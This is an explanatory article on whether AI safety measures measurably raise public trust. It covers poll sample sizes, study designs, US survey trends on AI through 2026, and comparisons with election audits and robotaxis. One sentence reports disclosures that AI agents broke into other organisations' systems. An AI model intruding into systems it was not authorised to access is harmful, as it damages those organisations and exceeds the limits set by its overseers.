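A bank can learn from usage data whether its customers' trust in its AI adviser has become better calibrated. Companies and governments often make the broader claim that a safety measure has "built public trust" in AI. To test that claim, researchers have to find out the views of people who have never used the adviser and may not have heard of the bank.

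### From one product to a whole public

Suppose the bank has a million customers in a country of 50 million adults. It publishes an excellent audit, and 10% of its customers go from distrusting AI to trusting it. That would be a very good result for the bank, but only 0.2% of the country's adults have changed their minds.

Even a measure that covers a whole industry will probably have less effect on the public than on people in an experiment, for several reasons:

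- Participants read the message because researchers put it in front of them. Most of the public never sees it.
- Participants read it on its own, while the public gets it alongside news of layoffs and hacks.
- Researchers usually ask for opinions within minutes, but a pollster may call months later.
- Experiments ask about the product they describe. Polls tend to ask about "AI", and a customer can trust her bank's adviser without changing her view of AI.

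People don't always notice AI when they see it, and they are even less likely to notice an audit of the model behind it. In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults by Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, 10% were not sure whether they had ever read an AI summary at the top of their search results (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*).

A measure that prevents a disaster also keeps public opinion from worsening as a result of that disaster, even among people who never hear of the measure. Polls can't detect this effect because it leaves opinions unchanged.

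### How many people a poll needs

To detect a change between two polls, researchers need enough people in each:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true shares before and after. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. To detect a rise from 50% to 53%, each poll needs about 4,350 people.

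The number of survey respondents needed grows with the square of the precision required. If a fifth of the public hears of a safety measure, and hearing of it raises their trust by 5 points, the national change is 1 point.

| True change from 50% | People needed in each poll |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,600 |
| 3 points | 4,350 |
| 1 point | 39,000 |
| 0.2 points (the bank's audit) | 980,000 |

Real polls need somewhat more respondents, because few are simple random samples. Pew's October 2026 poll on AI had 5,273 respondents and a margin of error of 1.5 points, according to Park (2026), in *Methodology*. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of about 1.35 points. Pew oversampled young and Asian adults and then weighted the answers to match the population, which reduced the poll's precision somewhat. The poll is about as precise as a simple random sample of 4,300, so two polls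 like it could just about detect a change of 3 points.

If the true change were 1 point, two such polls would show a significant difference only about 15% of the time. A measured difference has to exceed 2.1 points to be significant, so any significant rise would be more than twice the true change. A company that publicises only its significant results will therefore exaggerate its success, even if it reports those results accurately.

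The margin of error also doesn't account for bias from people not taking part. Pew got responses from 88% of the panel members it invited, but the rate falls to 3% after counting everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it. If people who distrust institutions are less willing to join panels, every poll will overstate trust. If that bias is steady, it distorts the measured level of trust more than the measured change between polls.

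### What each study design can show about cause

| Design | What researchers compare | What it can show about cause |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated polls | Samples of the public before and after | Opinion changed, for whatever reason |
| Panel | The same people before and after | Which people changed, and whether they had heard of the measure |
| Staggered release | Regions that have the measure and regions still waiting for it | The measure's effect, if the regions would otherwise have changed alike |
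| Survey experiment | Randomly chosen groups who read different texts | The effect of reading about the measure |

Repeated polls are the evidence that companies most often have, but they are the weakest evidence of what caused a change in opinion. In Gallup surveys, the share of Americans who said AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. A company that introduced a safety seal in 2024 could have claimed that the seal caused the 9-point fall, but by the same reasoning the seal also caused the 8-point rise that followed.

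A panel needs fewer people because researchers compare each person's answers with their own earlier ones. If answers before and after the measure have a correlation of 0.7, researchers can detect a 1-point change with about 12,000 people instead of 39,000 in each poll. They can also check whether opinion changed more among people who had heard of the measure. But those people may follow technology news more closely, and so have heard more about other events that year. Being asked about AI every few months may also make panel members pay more attention to it than other people do.

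Staggered release gives better evidence. Suppose a government requires banks in the north to have their AI advisers audited from March, and banks in the south from September. Between February and August, trust in AI falls from 40% to 38% in the north and from 41% to 36% in the south. Trust fell 3 points less in the north, which suggests that the audits helped. Detecting a 3-point difference between the two declines requires surveying about 8,300 people in each region in each month, or about 33,000 interviews in all.

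With only two regions, a wave of layoffs in the south would produce the same pattern. The government would do better to use many regions and choose their order at random. People in the south may also read about the northern audits, which would shrink the difference between the regions. Software companies usually release a feature everywhere at once, so researchers can seldom use this design unless somebody plans for it.

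A survey experiment can establish cause because it randomly assigns what people read. But it measures a message's effect only on people who read it, so researchers also need to know how many people the message reaches. Suppose an experiment with 1,600 people in each group finds that the message raises trust by 5 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 8.5. If a poll finds that 20% of the public has heard of the measure, multiplying 5 points by 20% gives a national effect of about 1 point, probably between 0.3 and 1.7. Detecting that effect directly would take two polls of 39,000 people each.

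The shortcut assumes that hearing about the measure in daily life persuades people as much as reading about it in an experiment. It probably persuades them less, so the result is closer to an upper bound than to a best estimate. The shortcut is still the most practical method for most companies, and it requires them to find out how many people have heard of their work.

### What Americans told pollsters up to late 2026

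Pew has the longest series. It asks US adults whether they are more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited about "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life". The table shows the percentage who were more concerned, as reported in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026).

| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
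|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |

Nearly all of the overall rise in concern came between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. The total has hardly changed since then, but only because a 13-point rise among the youngest adults offset a 12-point fall among those aged 50 to 64, so a company that looked only at the total would miss both changes.

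The latest figures come from a survey of 3,488 people on 22–28 June 2026. Pew's newer survey, on 12–18 October, asked about particular effects of AI, and those answers did become more negative. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026), published on 9 December, reports that more people worry that AI is moving too fast. The shares who expect AI to have a negative impact on the environment and on school education over the next 20 years rose sharply, mainly because of young adults.

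Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that attitudes toward AI improved until 2025 and then worsened, based on the survey series Gallup runs with Bentley University. The share of Americans who trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27%, still above the levels of 2023 and 2024. Among adults under 30, that share fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%.

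Such figures depend heavily on the question asked. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask*, compared five surveys for the research website Our World in Data on 16 November. He left out opt-in polls, which anyone can join, because they can be badly biased. The table shows four of the five surveys.

| Survey | Dates in 2026 | People | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | 19–23 March | 1,397 | 55% expect more harm | 34% expect more good |
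| Gallup | 4–11 May | 3,270 | 39% say more harm than good | 9% say more good than harm |
| Pew | 22–28 June | 3,488 | 52% more concerned | 9% more excited |
| Ipsos | 9–13 October | 2,545 | 17% say "extremely bad" for society | 2% say "extremely good" |

The fifth survey, by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, also found more negative views than positive ones. But negative answers outnumbered positive ones by nearly six to one in Pew's survey and by less than two to one in Quinnipiac's. Pew and Gallup offered a middle answer, which 37% and 52% of their respondents chose, respectively, while 89% of Quinnipiac's respondents chose one of its two answers. A company could therefore appear to have gained goodwill just by switching from Pew's question to Quinnipiac's.

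Small changes of wording can also affect the results. In 2021, Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began with a short definition, so comparisons with that year are less exact than the table suggests. Questions about whether AI is moving too fast vary even more. In Pew's February survey, 63% said that AI was advancing too quickly, and Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports 64% in an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October. But when Morning Consult gave people a list of 16 complaints about AI companies in May, only 31% chose "moving too fast". Many people who agree with a complaint when asked about it directly don't pick it from a list.

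*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of research mostly from North America and Europe, found mixed evidence in January 2025 on whether people were more positive or negative about AI, and too few high-quality studies that track opinion over time. The 2026 surveys give a clearer answer for the United States, but not for everywhere else. In an Ipsos survey of 30 countries, the share of people who said AI products have more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The share who said these products made them nervous also rose slightly, to 52%.

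The Ipsos figures stop in April 2025, when American attitudes on Gallup's measure were also improving. The 2026 figures for the other countries may show the same reversal, so the United States may not be an exception.

### Why worse opinions do not show that engineering failed

Use of AI grew while attitudes toward it worsened. Gottfried and colleagues report that 49% of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024. The 2024 question was worded differently and went only to people who had heard of chatbots, so the true rise may be somewhat different. People can find a chatbot useful and still dislike what AI is doing to the country. In the 2026 survey, 40% expected AI to be bad for society, while 31% expected it to be bad for them personally.

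The polls can't establish that years of work on security and accuracy improved the products but did nothing for public trust, because too much else changed during that time.

Fear of job losses, which better engineering does not address, grew. McClain and Park report that 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. On Gallup's similar question about the next 10 years, the figure rose from 73% to 79% in one year.

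Between Pew's 2024 and 2026 surveys, a Republican replaced a Democrat as president, and the parties swapped positions on whether the government can regulate AI effectively.

| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
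| | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

Democrats' distrust of the government's ability rose by 20 points, a far larger change than any label or explanation is likely to produce nationally. Overall distrust of companies appears unchanged because Republicans became more confident in them and Democrats less. Changes of this size would hide the effect of a safety measure that moved everyone by a point or two.

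From July 2026 onwards, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. These disclosures are another possible cause of the results of Pew's October survey, but they came too late to explain those of Gallup's May survey or Pew's June survey on concern and excitement. Checking dates can also rule out a company's claim that it caused a rise in trust.

Most of these polls also did not ask about anything that security engineers do, though a few questions come closer. In Pew's February survey, 71% expected the growing use of AI to make their personal information less secure, and 3% expected it to become more secure. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that about half of respondents in Pew's June survey thought AI would make patients' health information less secure. A change in answers like these would be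 better evidence about privacy engineering than a change in the general mood. But a person may expect less security because criminals use AI to steal data, and protecting an AI adviser well would not prevent that.

None of this means that the engineering succeeded. A company that claims opinion would have been even worse without its safeguards needs a comparison group to show it, just as its critics do to show the opposite. However, the polls make a very large benefit unlikely, because if technical measures had raised Americans' trust by 10 points, other events would have had to lower it by more than 10 to produce the decline.

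### Post-election audits

Election officials in the United States face a similar problem. After an election, many states check a sample of ballots against the original count, partly to reassure voters. In a working draft, *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*, Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues (2023) studied 2,000 Americans to test whether these checks do reassure voters.

In one experiment, everyone read that a Democrat had won a presidential election. Some also read that an audit had left the outcome unchanged, and some of those read that the audit had found a difference of 0.02% or 1% in the vote count. News of the audit alone did not raise confidence. Adding either number slightly raised confidence that the right candidate had won, but not that the election was secure or that officials had counted votes as intended. Only two of the nine comparisons were statistically significant,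 both barely, so this is weak evidence. The results also conflict with a 2012 experiment by Traugott and Conrad, in which news of an audit did raise trust.

In another experiment, people chose which of two counties had the more reliable election result. The researchers varied six features of the election and its audit.

| Feature | Raised confidence | Lowered it or made no clear difference |
|---|---|---|
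| Publication of results | Posted publicly (the largest effect), given to the media | Not shared (lowered it) |
| Share of votes checked | 10% | 5% (no difference), 1% (lowered it) |
| Auditor | Outside contractor | State or local officials (no difference) |
| Ballots counted wrongly | 10 | 0 or 100 (no difference) |

The winner's party and the office at stake made no clear difference overall. Jaffe and colleagues conclude that how officials conduct an audit matters more than what it finds. This suggests that an AI company should publish its results in full, including errors, and check a large sample.

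But that conclusion depends on the range of findings. The researchers chose realistic numbers of wrongly counted ballots, and real audits rarely find more than a dozen, so every audit in the experiment had reassuring results. The way results were published, by contrast, ranged from completely open to secret. An audit finding that the wrong candidate had been declared the winner would surely have mattered more than where officials posted it. The Singapore experiment on AI companies had the same weakness, because it compared good products only with excellent ones.

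Three other differences weaken the comparison between election audits and AI audits. An election audit mainly checks who won, and a few miscounted ballots don't change that, but if an AI adviser is wrong 1% of the time, each error may cost a customer money. An election is also over when the audit begins, while a company can update its adviser the day after an audit. And voters can easily picture people recounting paper ballots, but not someone testing a neural network.

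Findings about which auditors people prefer may not carry over to AI either. Republicans and independents preferred outside contractors, while Democrats trusted them less, probably because Republican politicians had hired outsiders for disputed reviews of the 2020 election in Arizona and Wisconsin. Opinions of AI auditors could also divide by party if one party adopts those auditors.

About half of the participants said they did not know how many states audit their elections, even though the subject was heavily publicised. An AI company should expect fewer people to know about its own audits.

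### Self-driving cars

In 2025, the robotaxi company Waymo published a study of 56.7 million miles its self-driving cars had driven without a human driver. The cars had about 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Waymo's own staff led the study, but it is far better evidence of safety than most other AI products have.

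National opinion did not follow that record closely. The American motoring organisation AAA regularly asks drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle. The share who said yes rose from 55% in 2022 to 68% in 2023, then fell to 66% in 2024 and 61% in 2025. So a larger share of drivers were afraid in 2025 than in 2022, although the cars had covered many more miles. The rise to 68% came before the best-known accident, in October 2023, when a robotaxi operated by Cruise dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco.

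Opinion seems to have improved more where people saw robotaxis every day. In polls by GrowSF, a political group in San Francisco, support for robotaxis rose from under half of the city's voters in 2023 to about two-thirds in 2025. This fits the idea that experience persuades people more than statistics do. However, the local and national polls used different questions, and San Franciscans may differ from other Americans in how quickly they accept new technology. Because robotaxis reached different cities in different years, researchers could test this properly by asking the same question in every city before and after the cars arrived.

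Gallup's figures are another reason for caution about crediting a good safety record with improving public opinion. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of Americans who said that AI drives worse than people fell by 7 points. But the share who said that it gives worse financial advice fell by 6 points, and the share who said that it gives worse medical advice fell by 5, although neither task has a public record like the one for crashes. People may have become more impressed with AI in general. Over the same period, the share who said that AI does more harm than good barely changed, so people can think more highly of AI's abilities without feeling better about it.

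Waymo also has advantages that the bank lacks. Crashes are visible, companies have to report them to the authorities, and robotaxis can be compared with human drivers. People who never ride in a robotaxi can still see one stop for pedestrians. The bank's adviser gives its answers in private, so people who don't use it can't see that it is working well.

### Checking a claim that a measure "built public trust"

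A reader can use these questions to judge such a claim:

- **Whose trust changed?** Customers who chose to use a product are not the public, and members of an opt-in panel may not resemble either.
- **What exactly did the pollster ask?** The wording, the answer options and the order should be the same before and after. A rise in use or in stated familiarity is not a rise in trust.
- **Does the question concern what the measure protects?** A privacy tool should change expectations about data before it changes the general mood about AI.
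- **How many people had heard of the measure?** If only 5% had, it would have to move each of them a long way to produce even a small national change.
- **Could the polls have detected the effect?** With 1,000 people in each poll, the margin of error for a change is more than 4 points in either direction.
- **What would have happened otherwise?** The claim needs a comparison, such as a region still waiting for the measure or a randomly chosen group that heard nothing about it.
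- **Do the dates fit?** Trust that rose before anyone knew of the measure must have risen for some other reason.
- **Did someone choose the result afterwards?** If a company tracks 20 unrelated questions and nothing has really changed, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a significant difference.
- **Do the main groups agree?** A steady total can hide young and old people, or supporters of different parties, moving in opposite directions.
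- **Did the effect last?** A second poll six months later is more informative than a larger one the day after the announcement.
- **Did the system deserve more trust?** If independent tests show no improvement, a rise in trust is a reason for concern.
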